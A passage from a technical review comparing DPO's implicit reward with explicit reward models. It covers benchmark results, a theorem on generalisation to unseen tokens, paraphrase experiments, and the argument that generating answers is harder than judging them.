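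### The conflict over mathematics and code

In the 2024 experiments, Gemma-2B's explicit reward was more accurate than its implicit reward on RewardBench reasoning (83.0% versus 71.7%) after training on UltraFeedback. The 2025 experiments also drew their training data from UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench, but there the implicit reward was more accurate on both mathematics and code.

The earlier and later results disagree mostly about the explicit model. In the later experiments it scored 51.3% on mathematics and 75.4% on code, so no weighted average of the two could reach 83.0%. The implicit reward scored 73.7% on mathematics and 83.0% on code, not far from the earlier 71.7%. The main question is therefore why the explicit model did so much worse.

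| | Lin and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs from UltraFeedback | about 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Passes over the data | 1 explicit, 2 implicit | 5 for both |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ explicit, 10⁻⁶ implicit | 10⁻⁶ for both |
| β | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Choice of settings | best validation accuracy for each reward | same settings, with similar training loss |
| Models tested on RewardBench | Gemma-2B | six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters |
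| Test pairs | standard categories, under 1,500 pairs each | 200 in mathematics and 200 in code |

The β value can't be responsible, since an explicit reward model doesn't use β. The learning rate is a more plausible cause, but Razin and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama-3.1-8B when they tried lower and higher learning rates, and when they varied β for the implicit reward. They ran these checks on only one model and only in the chat experiment.

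Tuning each reward separately shows more fairly what each can achieve, while using the same settings for both better isolates the effect of how the reward is computed. In the tuning runs for Gemma-7B, validation accuracy ranged from 80.0% to 81.4% for the explicit model and from 78.1% to 80.5% for the implicit reward. A poor choice of settings can therefore lower accuracy by about as much as the average gap between the two rewards. But Lin and colleagues selected settings by accuracy on UltraFeedback alone, and their tuning results don't include accuracy on unfamiliar data.

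The test pairs also differ, because Razin and colleagues excluded every example with a prompt or answer longer than 512 tokens. If length helps distinguish good solutions from bad ones in RewardBench, this exclusion could change the mathematics scores considerably.

The amount of training data seems the most promising explanation. In the 2025 experiments, both rewards ranked over 99% of their 2,000 training pairs correctly, with an average loss below 0.04. A loss of 0.04 corresponds to a reward margin of 3.2, which for the implicit reward at β = 0.01 means shifting the log-odds between two answers by about 320 nats. Both rewards had practically memorised a small dataset, whereas the 2024 models were trained on many more pairs, once or twice each.

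On UltraFeedback itself, the smaller dataset lowers the implicit reward's accuracy more than the explicit model's. The implicit reward scored 64.6% after 2,000 pairs, compared with 74.8% to 81.7% in the 2024 experiments. The explicit model scored 75.2%, only slightly below the earlier Gemma-2B's 77.5%.

On reasoning, the explicit reward model may need more data than DPO's implicit reward. It trailed by 15 points after training on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs (weighting mathematics and code equally) and by 11.6 after training on Arena's 22,000 pairs. It led by 5.4 points after training on HH-RLHF's 115,000 pairs and by 11.2 after training on about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs. A larger UltraFeedback sample also contains more prompts that involve calculation or programming, so these subjects are less out of distribution for a model trained on it.

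The explicit model's accuracy on RewardBench's math problems also varied unusually widely between seeds in the 2025 experiments, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points compared with 0.8 for the implicit reward. This may be because training on 2,000 chat pairs left the explicit model's scores for mathematical answers largely undetermined.

This evidence is circumstantial because the four training sets differ in content and judges as well as size, and the models differ too. The 2024 RewardBench results come from a single small model, which may be unusual. Settling the question would require training the same models on increasing amounts of UltraFeedback, tuning each reward separately, and reporting separate scores for mathematics and code.

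### Model size and later variants of DPO

Neither set of experiments tests models larger than 8 billion parameters. The 2024 results are not enough to establish whether the gap closes as models grow. The explicit model's average lead out of distribution is 3.7 points for Gemma-2B and 1.4 for Gemma-7B, but these are only two sizes from one model family, and the lead is 3.2 points for Mistral-7B, which is about as large as Gemma-7B.

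The training objective can also affect how well an implicit reward transfers. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) compared several DPO variants trained on UltraFeedback and also measured their reward accuracy on two datasets not used in training, HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2. DPO+SFT and DPOP, which both add a term to keep preferred answers probable, lost more reward accuracy than the other methods. These accuracies are calculated from a length-normalised reward, so they are not directly comparable with those of Lin and colleagues.

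## How do released DPO models score on reward-model benchmarks?

Released DPO models usually score below the best explicit reward models, although some beat explicit models trained on the same data. On RMGAP, a benchmark from May 2026, the explicit reward model in the Tülu 3 family is 7.3 percentage points more accurate than the DPO model of the same size. On RM-Bench in 2024, DPO models scored 2 to 5 points higher than their explicit counterparts.

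### Scoring a DPO model

Reward-model benchmarks mostly report reward accuracy. For a DPO model, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) compares the two answers' log-ratios, which are their implicit rewards without the factor β. Leaving out β doesn't change which answer scores higher, so scoring a DPO model requires its reference model but not its β. Developers don't always say which reference model they used. Lambert and colleagues give the examples of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the Qwen chat models, whose documentation says only that they were trained with DPO.

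One way round a missing reference model is to rank answers by the DPO model's own probabilities. The result is then a ranking accuracy, with its bias towards short answers. Lambert and colleagues scored 14 DPO models both ways, and all of them did worse without the reference model, by 4.5 to 18 points. The average loss was 11.6 points. Five of the models show the pattern:

| Model | With reference | Without | Change in easy chat | Change in hard chat | Change in safety | Change in reasoning |
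|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 64.2% | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8% | 62.9% | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | 78.0% | 62.5% | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 75.4% | 64.5% | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3% | 66.8% | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |

Reasoning is the exception, with accuracy rising by an average of 3 points across the 14 models without the reference model. Many of the reasoning pairs consist of correct code and a buggy version that differs by only a token or two. A competent language model probably assigns the buggy version a lower probability even before preference training, and the implicit reward subtracts that difference.

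Using the wrong reference model can be worse than using none. When Lambert and colleagues used a similar but different base model as the reference, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. In the blue sky example, the trained model gave the right answer a log-probability of −40 and the wrong one −38, while the reference model gave them −42 and −35, so the log-ratios were +2 and −3. If the benchmark instead used a reference model that gives both answers −41, the log-ratios would be +1 and +3, and the wrong answer would score higher. Two language models' log-probabilities for a long answer can easily differ by several nats, and preference training may have changed the log-odds by no more than that.

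A poorly matched reference model may also explain the Qwen row. Without the reference model, all three Qwen chat models in the comparison gained 25 to 36 points on easy chat, while most of the other models lost 6 to 16. This is only a guess, since the Qwen models' hard chat scores fell by about 30 points.

### RMGAP

In most benchmarks, one answer counts as better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward can adapt to the preference that a prompt expresses. Each of its 1,097 instances has four answers to the same task, written by language models in styles that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model then wrote a prompt that makes that answer the most suitable of the four, and two paraphrases of the prompt. In one instance, the task is to define armed robbery. Someone preparing legal documents should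 get the terse, formal definition, and someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers should get the long, casual explanation.

A reward that didn't depend on the prompt would always rank the four answers in the same order. Since each answer is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three, that reward would score the right answer above the wrong one in exactly 50% of pairs, and above all three wrong ones 25% of the time.

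| Model | Reward | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | explicit | 69.97% | 49.16% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | explicit | 62.68% | 39.26% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | implicit | 55.38% | 31.07% |
| Zephyr-7B-β | implicit | 54.48% | 29.91% |
| Any reward that ignores the prompt | | 50% | 25% |

Skywork has the highest pairwise accuracy of the 24 model configurations that Zhou and Li tested. The explicit Tülu reward model scores higher than the Tülu DPO model in all four subject areas, by 5 points on reasoning, 6 on writing, and about 9 each on chat and safety. Its pairwise accuracy is 12.7 points higher than that of a reward that ignores the prompt, while the DPO model's is 5.4 points higher.

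Zhou and Li also measured consistency, the share of cases in which a reward ranks the four answers the same way for all three wordings of a prompt. The explicit Tülu model was consistent in about 60% of cases, and the two DPO models in 56% and 59%. The DPO models' consistency is high given their low accuracy, since three explicit models with pairwise accuracies of 65% to 68% were consistent in only 49% to 52% of cases.

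A reward that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent, so the DPO models' low accuracy and fairly high consistency suggest that their rankings depend too little on the prompt. Answer length may contribute, because RMGAP sums the log-ratios of all tokens without correcting for length, and the most verbose answers average 1,117 tokens, compared with 528 for the tersest. If training made tokens slightly less likely on average, long answers would tend to score lower regardless of the prompt.

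Zhou and Li say that the two Tülu models were built from the same language model, or backbone, but do not say that they share preference data or training settings. The 7.3-point difference is therefore weaker evidence than the comparisons in the previous section, where both rewards were trained on the same preference pairs.

RMGAP also tests only one part of what makes a reward a good utility estimate. All four answers are meant to be good, and Zhou and Li checked the mathematics and code for correctness, so the benchmark measures how well a reward matches style to a request, not whether it can spot a wrong answer. Language models wrote all the answers and the tailored prompts, and real users may express their preferences less clearly.

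### RM-Bench

DPO models did better on RM-Bench, the benchmark described earlier that separates style from correctness. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, compared DPO models from the Tülu 2.5 series with explicit reward models from the same series, trained on the same preference datasets. These are the average accuracies:

| Training data | Explicit | Implicit | DPO model without its reference |
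|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 56.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% |
| Nectar | 54.1% | 58.8% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2% | 57.5% | 47.8% |

The implicit reward scores higher than the explicit reward models on all four datasets, by an average of 3.8 points. Without the reference model, the DPO models score lower than the explicit ones in every comparison, and two of them score below chance.

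Liu, Yao and colleagues suggest that the DPO models' advantage comes from the reference model. Their results show that the implicit reward needs its reference model, which follows from its definition, but they don't explain why it would beat an explicit reward model. RM-Bench's choice of subjects may partly explain the advantage, since two of its four subject areas are mathematics and code, where Razin and colleagues also found that the implicit reward outperformed explicit reward models after training on chat data.

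In the overall ranking of nearly 40 models, explicit reward models took the first 13 places, led by Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (70.1%). The two best DPO models, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (64.8%) and Tülu 2 DPO 13B (63.8%), came next. Both scored slightly higher than an explicit Tülu reward model with 70 billion parameters (63.0%).

The two DPO models have similar averages but opposite style biases. On easy pairs, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, Tülu scored 86.9% and SOLAR 57.5%. On hard pairs, where the wrong answer does, Tülu fell to 37.7% and SOLAR rose to 69.4%, the best hard score among the top 20 models. DPO training evidently doesn't produce a consistent bias towards or against elaborate style.

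### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

RewardBench's 2024 ranking of open models put ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, an explicit reward model, first with 89.0%. The highest-ranked DPO models were StableLM 2 12B Chat, in eighth place with 77.4%, and Tülu 2 DPO 70B, in tenth with 76.1%.

The DPO models lost many of their points on one category, made up of test sets from older preference datasets such as HH-RLHF, SHP and summaries of Reddit posts. Among the top 20 models, those trained with DPO scored 48% to 56% on these sets, while those trained as classifiers scored 71% to 75%. The category has half the weight of the others. Leaving it out would give StableLM 2 an average of 81.0% and move it to sixth place.

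Lambert and colleagues conclude that DPO models fail to generalise to this older data, but training data probably explains more of the gap than the type of reward does. When Lin and colleagues trained an explicit and an implicit reward on UltraFeedback, the explicit one scored only 1 to 2 points higher on HH-RLHF and summaries, and neither exceeded 63%. Some explicit models on RewardBench had trained on the training portions of these datasets. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Starling reward models had not trained on them and still did well.

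DPO models did best relative to explicit reward models on hard chat, which includes answers to a subtly different question from the one asked. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 70.2% and SOLAR 68.6%. Both were behind ArmoRM (76.8%) but ahead of much larger explicit models such as Starling-RM-34B (57.2%).

High scores on RewardBench's mathematics pairs are harder to interpret because the correct solution is a reference answer written by a person, while the incorrect one comes from a language model. A reward can therefore score well by distinguishing human from model writing. Lambert and colleagues also warn that formatting in the reasoning category may reveal which answer is correct.

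*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test than the original RewardBench. It uses mostly new prompts written by people and, in most categories, requires picking one correct answer out of four. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranks first in the paper with 84.1%. The 21 models listed appear to be explicit reward models or language models prompted to act as judges, with no DPO implicit rewards among them.

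The paper also reports how a DPO model performs as an assistant. Tülu 3 8B averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before preference training and 60.3 after DPO. Malik and colleagues also trained the initial model by reinforcement learning with 17 explicit reward models. Reward models that suited the model being trained produced about the same result as DPO, whether they scored 49.8% or 68.5% on RewardBench 2 or anywhere in between. DPO can thus produce a competitive assistant, but this doesn't show that its implicit reward is accurate.

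### Why released models are hard to compare

Differences in training data can change scores by as much as the gap between the two types of reward. The DPO models Zephyr-7B-α and Zephyr-7B-β differ only in how the developers filtered UltraFeedback, according to Lambert and colleagues. On RewardBench's safety category, α scores 74.3% and β 61.0%, almost twice the gap between the Tülu models on RMGAP.

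Scores also depend on the starting model and training settings. Malik and colleagues trained many explicit reward models under controlled conditions. On mathematics, those built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored higher than those built on versions of Llama 3.1 ten times as large. For every starting model, training on two preference datasets together gave higher average scores than training on either alone. A second pass over the data sometimes helped.

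Released models are also built for different purposes. Developers of explicit reward models want accurate scores and can use benchmark results to choose between versions, while developers of DPO models mostly want a good assistant and may never measure its implicit reward. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less for other developers' models than for their own, a possible sign that some developers had tuned their models to the original benchmark. Any such tuning would make explicit models look better than DPO models for reasons unrelated to how they compute rewards. Age also confounds the comparison on RMGAP, where the DPO models date from 2023 and 2024 and the winning Skywork model from 2025.

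Even among explicit reward models, a higher benchmark score doesn't reliably mean a more useful reward. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models in RLHF. Liu, Yao and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.21 between RewardBench scores and later performance, and 0.55 for their own benchmark, but they compared only four reward models. For choosing the best of 16 answers, Malik and colleagues found a much stronger correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen answers, across 113 reward models.

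## Does the implicit reward follow wording more than meaning?

The implicit reward seems to depend more on an answer's exact words than an explicit reward model does. Razin and colleagues derived this from how each reward changes during training and confirmed it in a small experiment, where the implicit reward ordered only about 2% of reworded answer pairs correctly. The case is strongest for very short answers made of new words. In long answers, other influences also affect the implicit reward, and its accuracy on translated text is higher than we would expect if only wording mattered.

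A utility estimate should depend mainly on an answer's meaning. "Yes" and "Certainly" are worth about the same to someone who asks whether a shop is open, so training that raises the reward of one should raise the reward of the other.

### How one training step changes an explicit reward

Suppose training takes one gradient step on a pair with prompt x, preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻. How does this step change the reward of a different answer ȳ to a different prompt x̄? For a small learning rate η,

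change in r(x̄, ȳ) ≈ −η ⟨∇r(x̄, ȳ), ∇loss(x, y⁺, y⁻)⟩

The gradient ∇ lists how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and the dot product measures how much this changes the reward of the unseen answer.

To get a readable result, Razin and colleagues hold the hidden representations fixed and train only the final layer. They justify this by pointing to reward models that performed competitively with the rest of the network frozen. For an explicit reward model, the final layer is the vector u, and the reward is ⟨u, h(x̄, ȳ)⟩. Its gradient is therefore just h(x̄, ȳ). The gradient of the loss is −g · (h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)), where g is the probability that the reward currently gives to the wrong choice. Multiplying the two gives

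change in explicit reward(x̄, ȳ) = ηg · ⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩

An unseen answer gains reward if its hidden representation aligns more closely with the preferred answer's than with the rejected answer's. Its individual words affect the reward only through that representation. Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings similarly, so an answer can gain reward even if it shares no words with the training data.

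### The same step for the implicit reward

The implicit reward's final layer is the matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and turns a hidden representation into next-token probabilities. Raising a token's log-probability pushes that token's row towards the current hidden representation and pushes each other row away in proportion to its token's probability.

Now compare one token a in the unseen answer with one token b in a training answer. Let h_a and h_b be the hidden representations of the text *before* each token, and let p and q be the model's next-token probabilities at those two points. The dot product of the two log-probability gradients is ρ · ⟨h_a, h_b⟩, with

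ρ = 1[a = b] − q(a) − p(b) + Σ_v p(v)q(v)

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and measures how much the two sets of probabilities overlap. Adding up all combinations of tokens gives the total effect:

change in implicit reward(x̄, ȳ) ≈ ηgβ² · [Σ ρ⟨h_a, h_b⟩ over a in ȳ and b in y⁺ − Σ ρ⟨h_a, h_b⟩ over a in ȳ and b in y⁻]

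If all three answers have 100 tokens, there are 20,000 terms.

When the tokens match, ρ is always positive, so similar contexts raise the reward of the unseen answer, much as they do for an explicit reward model. When the tokens differ, only the overlap term is positive, and ρ becomes negative if each token would have been likely in the other's place, as is typical of synonyms. A term with negative ρ lowers the reward of an answer that resembles the preferred one, and lowers it more when the two contexts are more similar. The signs are reversed for terms that involve the rejected answer, so a paraphrase of that answer can gain reward.

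### An example with four one-word answers

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, "Yes", "Certainly", "No" and "Nope", and one training step prefers "Yes" to "No". In this invented example, the explicit reward model represents each answer with two numbers, the second of which reflects agreement: (1, 1) for "Yes", (1, 0.8) for "Certainly", (1, −1) for "No" and (1, −0.8) for "Nope". The difference between "Yes" and "No" is (0, 2), so the step changes the reward for "Certainly" by ηg × 0.8 × 2 = 1.6ηg.

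All four tokens follow the same prompt, so they share one hidden representation, whose length we set to 1. With the probabilities in the table, the overlap term is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. Comparing "Certainly" with "Yes" gives ρ = 0.30 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.40, and comparing it with "No" gives ρ = 0.30 − 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.20. The implicit reward of "Certainly" therefore changes by −0.40 − (−0.20) = −0.20, multiplied by ηgβ².

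| Answer | Initial probability | Change in explicit reward (× ηg) | Change in implicit reward (× ηgβ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| Certainly | 0.3 | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| No | 0.2 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Nope | 0.1 | −1.6 | −0.2 |

The step raises the implicit reward of "Yes" and lowers that of "Certainly", even though the row of U for "Certainly" does not change. The probability of "Certainly" falls because "Yes" gains more probability than "No" loses, and the probabilities must still add up to one. If "No" had been more likely than "Yes" at the start, "Certainly" would have gained a little instead.

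"Nope" falls by the same amount as "Certainly". After this step, the explicit model would score "Certainly" higher than "Nope", while the implicit reward would be the same for both.

### A theorem about unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this tie persists however long training lasts. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The hidden representations stay fixed.
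- Every answer in the training set is a single token.
- Both kinds of reward are able to rank the whole training set correctly.

It also requires a sufficiently small learning rate, and training must start from the reference model. The test prompts can be anything, but both answers in each test pair must be single tokens that never appear as answers in the training set.

Both rewards then reach 100% accuracy on the training set, and their training loss approaches zero. On the test pairs, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50% at every point in training. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly at least every test pair that a particular vector u\* ranks correctly. This vector is the max-margin separator of the training data, meaning the shortest vector that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1:

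u\* = the u with the smallest ‖u‖² such that ⟨u, h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩ ≥ 1 for every training pair

The proof for the implicit reward is short. A one-token answer has log-probability ⟨U_y, h(x)⟩ minus a normalising term that depends only on the prompt. The normalising term drops out of the margin between two answers, which leaves

reward margin = β⟨ΔU_{y⁺} − ΔU_{y⁻}, h(x)⟩

where ΔU_y is the change in the row for token y since the start of training. The loss therefore depends only on the rows of tokens that appear as training answers, and gradient descent never moves any other row. For two unseen tokens both changes are zero, so the margin is zero too. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a correct answer, which is where the 50% comes from.

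Training the explicit model is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between hidden representations. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that if some vector separates such data perfectly, gradient descent makes the direction of the weight vector u converge to that of the max-margin separator. Which answer scores higher depends only on the direction of u, not its length.

The theorem guarantees that the implicit reward fails but shows only that the explicit model can succeed. If the hidden representations don't place "Certainly" on the same side as "Yes", u\* will rank the new pair wrongly, and the explicit model may too. The theorem also doesn't cover pairs with one familiar answer. In the example, the implicit reward correctly ranks "Yes" above "Nope" and "Certainly" above "No", because training moved one row in each pair.

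### Agreement and disagreement in new words

Razin and colleagues tested whether the problem occurs when the whole network is trained. They used prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that express personality traits and opinions. Each prompt asks a language model whether it agrees with a statement. The researchers wrote four preferred answers that agree, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected answers that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They randomly assigned each prompt one preferred answer and one rejected answer.

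They trained both rewards on 80 prompts and kept 40 for testing. The starting models were Pythia-1B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, with three random seeds each. For the test they also wrote new answers with the same meanings: "My response would be certainly" or "absolutely" for agreement, and "I lean toward not really" or "nope" for disagreement. The accuracies are averages over all the models and seeds:

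| Answers | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Training | 100% | 100% |
| Original wording | New | 100% | 100% |
| New wording | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| New wording | New | 100% | 1.9% |

The implicit reward remained extremely inaccurate on the new wording even when the researchers changed the learning rate or β. The max-margin separator they calculated from the models' representations before training ranked all the reworded pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the base models, so the explicit reward model's success agrees with the theorem.

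An accuracy of 2% is far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Anyone who used the reward to choose between two reworded answers would pick the one that disagrees about 49 times out of 50. Reversing the reward's sign would raise its accuracy to 98%, so it does distinguish the answers but ranks them backwards. Testing only on new prompts with familiar wording wouldn't reveal the problem, because accuracy there is 100%.

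The theorem predicts a tie for new tokens, so the reversal must come from something else. Overlap in wording is a likely cause. Both reworded agreeing answers begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected answers in the training data, while none of the preferred ones do. Every training pair with a rejected answer of this kind lowers the probability of starting with "My" relative to starting with "I", which is how both reworded disagreeing answers begin. ("In my view" contains "my", but tokenisers usually treat the two forms as different tokens.)

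This would still mean that the implicit reward follows wording, and the same overlap did not mislead the explicit model. But it makes the 2% a poor guide to paraphrases in general. There are only four different pairs of reworded answers, however many prompts they follow. If the agreeing answers had begun with "In my opinion", the same mechanism might have produced a high accuracy that also depended on wording rather than meaning.

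### Token probabilities are not the problem in themselves

The newer kind of explicit reward model, whose score is the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether an answer is good, also ranked all the reworded answers correctly. Its score also comes from the matrix U, so one might have expected it to share the implicit reward's weakness.

Razin and colleagues also derived the training step for a reward model that scores every answer by the probability of the token "Yes". Its coefficient again depends on token probabilities, but because the scored token is always "Yes", the tokens match on every preferred training answer and the coefficient can't be negative. On a rejected answer, where training raises the probability of "No", the coefficient can have either sign. The answer's own words enter only as part of the text that the model reads before it predicts "Yes" or "No". The implicit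 reward's difficulty with synonyms thus comes from scoring an answer by the probabilities of its own words.

### New prompts with familiar answers

An earlier analysis reached a more favourable conclusion about DPO. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, studied how training changes the implicit reward's margin on a new prompt x̄. For one-token answers and fixed hidden representations, each training pair i changes the new margin at a rate proportional to

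β² · g_i · s_i · ⟨h(x̄), h(x_i)⟩

Here g_i is again the probability given to the wrong choice, and s_i measures how much the new pair's answers overlap with the training pair's. It is 2 if both pairs have the same preferred and rejected answers, −2 if the two answers have swapped roles, and 0 if all four tokens are different.

The formula explains both results. When the answers are new, s_i is zero for every training pair, so the margin never moves, as in the theorem above. When the answers are the same, the margin grows if the new prompt resembles the training prompts. In that case, meaning can influence the implicit reward through the representation of the prompt.

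Im and Li turned this into a guarantee. They assume that prompts form K pairs of clusters, one pair for each concept, such as aversion to risk. One cluster in a pair contains prompts that fit the concept, and the other contains prompts that don't. All the prompts in a cluster have the same preferred answer and the same rejected answer, and the concepts lie along perpendicular directions in the space of hidden representations. If the clusters are narrow enough and their answers don't overlap too much, then with high probability a limited amount of training gives every training pair a positive margin. The share of new prompts that the implicit reward ranks wrongly is at most

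2KQ² · e^(−Q^(1/4)/6)

where Q is the number of training prompts in each cluster. This bound shows what happens in the limit but has no practical force. Even with a single concept, it only drops below 100% when Q exceeds about 5.6 billion. Im and Li give a tighter version in an appendix.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained all the parameters of Llama-2-7B with DPO on statements from 1 to 16 personas, each preceded by a question asking whether the model would say it. Margins grew on both training and new statements, though more slowly with more personas. They also checked the assumption about perpendicular directions. After they subtracted what all the representations had in common, the average similarity between different personas was close to zero.

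The Persona results agree with this, since the implicit reward was perfectly accurate on new prompts with the original answers. Razin and colleagues consider new answers the more realistic case, which is true of most chat data because two prompts rarely have the same answer. New answers are less common in classification and other tasks with a fixed set of short answers, so the implicit reward may transfer well there.

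### What changes in longer answers

Ordinary answers fall between these two extremes. An answer of several hundred tokens will be new as a whole, but almost all of its tokens will also appear in the training answers. The theorem therefore hardly ever applies literally. The sum over token pairs still applies as long as the representations stay fixed, and Im and Li found the same factors in their analysis of longer answers: matching tokens, token probabilities and overlap between distributions, each weighted by the similarity of the contexts.

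The sign of the total is hard to predict because there are thousands of positive and negative terms. Most pairs of different tokens will have a coefficient close to zero, because neither token is likely in the other's position. The contexts also include the earlier part of the answer, so the implicit reward can be sensitive to word order. For instance, it learned to recognise valid routes through a graph almost perfectly, even though the right and wrong answers were different orderings of the same numbers.

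The other large simplification is that the analysis holds representations fixed. In real training every layer changes, which adds terms to both formulas. Razin and colleagues argue that these terms don't cancel the effect, because their experiments trained all the parameters and the results still matched the predictions. That is true of the Persona experiment, but it used four very small models and a handful of stock phrases, so it can't show how large the added terms are in other settings. A change in an early layer could make many agreeing phrases more likely at once, including phrases that never occur in the training data.

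The translation tests suggest that the implicit reward may depend on more than wording. A French translation shares few tokens with the English answers used for training, so a reward based only on matching words should be close to 50% accurate there. But the implicit reward's accuracy stayed above 60% in both French and Spanish, and was at least as high as on the English paraphrases, which presumably share more tokens with the training data.

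DPO may therefore have changed the deeper layers in a way that carries over between languages. Length could also explain the result. A translation of a long answer is usually long too, so a reward that had learned to prefer long or short answers would keep much of its accuracy. Repeating the test with pairs of equally long answers would help separate the two explanations.

The mathematics results better fit the view that the implicit reward follows wording more than meaning. After training on RewardMATH, the implicit reward did little better than guessing on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, roughly as the theorem predicts for unfamiliar tokens.

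The account can explain why the explicit model loses its advantage on unfamiliar subjects. A direction in the hidden representations that separates good chat answers from bad ones may not separate correct code from incorrect code, even if the representations capture meaning well. But the account doesn't explain why the implicit reward was *more* accurate on code after both kinds of training. Razin and colleagues say that other factors probably affect how the two rewards generalise, and they don't settle when or why the implicit reward does better.

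### Noise as a competing explanation

Later work on a related type of reward gives a different reason for poor generalisation. An implicit process reward uses the same log-ratio to score individual tokens or steps, but it is trained only on verdicts about whole answers. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis concluding that such rewards can fit their training data as well as explicit ones but often generalise poorly. It attributes this to noise, because one verdict has to determine the credit for many tokens, which makes each token's credit unreliable.

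Noise of this kind could well affect DPO's implicit reward on long answers, since a preference between two answers doesn't show which words made the difference. More training data should reduce this noise, whereas a systematic dependence on wording could persist even with a large dataset if the good answers share the same phrases. However, purely random errors would move accuracy towards 50%, so they can't explain why the implicit reward ranked nearly all the reworded Persona answers the wrong way round.

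## What else could explain the accuracy gap?

Dependence on wording probably explains only part of the gap. The implicit reward may also need more preference data than an explicit reward model, because it divides an answer's score among the answer's tokens. Researchers have also suggested that the implicit reward does worse because generating good answers is harder than judging them, a language model can't express every reward, or the DPO objective takes a larger model to fit. These suggestions have some support as explanations of how well DPO trains language models, but less as explanations of reward accuracy.

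### Is generating harder than judging?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that for many language model tasks, verifying an answer is easier than generating one. Checking a route through a maze, for example, only requires confirming that it crosses no wall and ends at the exit, but finding a route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. An explicit reward model only has to judge answers, while DPO trains the generator directly.

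"All Roads Lead to Likelihood" proves that RLHF and DPO lead to the same language model if the two kinds of reward can represent the same functions and training finds the exact optimum. The explicit reward model also can't add any information about what people prefer, because it learns from the same pairs. Yet in the paper's experiments, training a reward model first helped.

The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. For each prompt, they sampled 25 summaries and used an explicit reward model to pick the best and worst. They then ran DPO on these new pairs, which amounts to one round of iterative DPO. The optimiser and settings were the same as for ordinary DPO. The resulting models had win rates 10 to 12 points higher, with GPT-4o as judge.

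Swamy and colleagues also compared the rewards themselves. They point out that earlier comparisons changed two things at once, since the implicit reward adds up token scores and subtracts the reference model's log-probability. They therefore trained a third reward that uses only the answer's log-probability. The explicit reward model was the most accurate on held-out pairs, followed by the log-probability reward and then DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when they used each reward to pick the best of many new summaries.

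Their explanation is easiest to see from what a single token contributes. Let s be a prompt followed by the beginning of an answer, and define

V(s) = β log(average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of s)

When a model is optimal for the reward r, the token a that comes after s contributes

β log(π_opt(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = V(s followed by a) − V(s)

Adding up the contributions gives r(x, y) − β log Z(x), as before. But each contribution depends on how answers with the same beginning are likely to turn out. In reinforcement learning, such a score for a single step is called a Q-function, and Swamy and colleagues argue that learning one is as hard as learning to generate good answers. An explicit reward model doesn't need to learn a Q-function because it only scores finished answers.

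On this view, an explicit reward model can learn a simple reward from relatively few preference pairs. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among the language models that are optimal for simple rewards.

The researchers tested the idea by narrowing the gap between generation and verification. In one experiment, the summaries had only two words, so choosing a word required almost no anticipation of later ones. The extra round of DPO then improved the win rate by about one point at most. In another, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a summary written by a person. Judging a summary this way requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The extra round gave no improvement in this experiment.

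Judging ordinary summaries also seems fairly easy, since explicit reward models much smaller than the language model chose the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the language model's size.

Both tests fit the hypothesis, but they measured the trained models' summaries, so they don't show whether the difference in reward accuracy disappears too. Two-word summaries also leave less room for one method to outperform another, whatever the reason.

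### Verifying without generating

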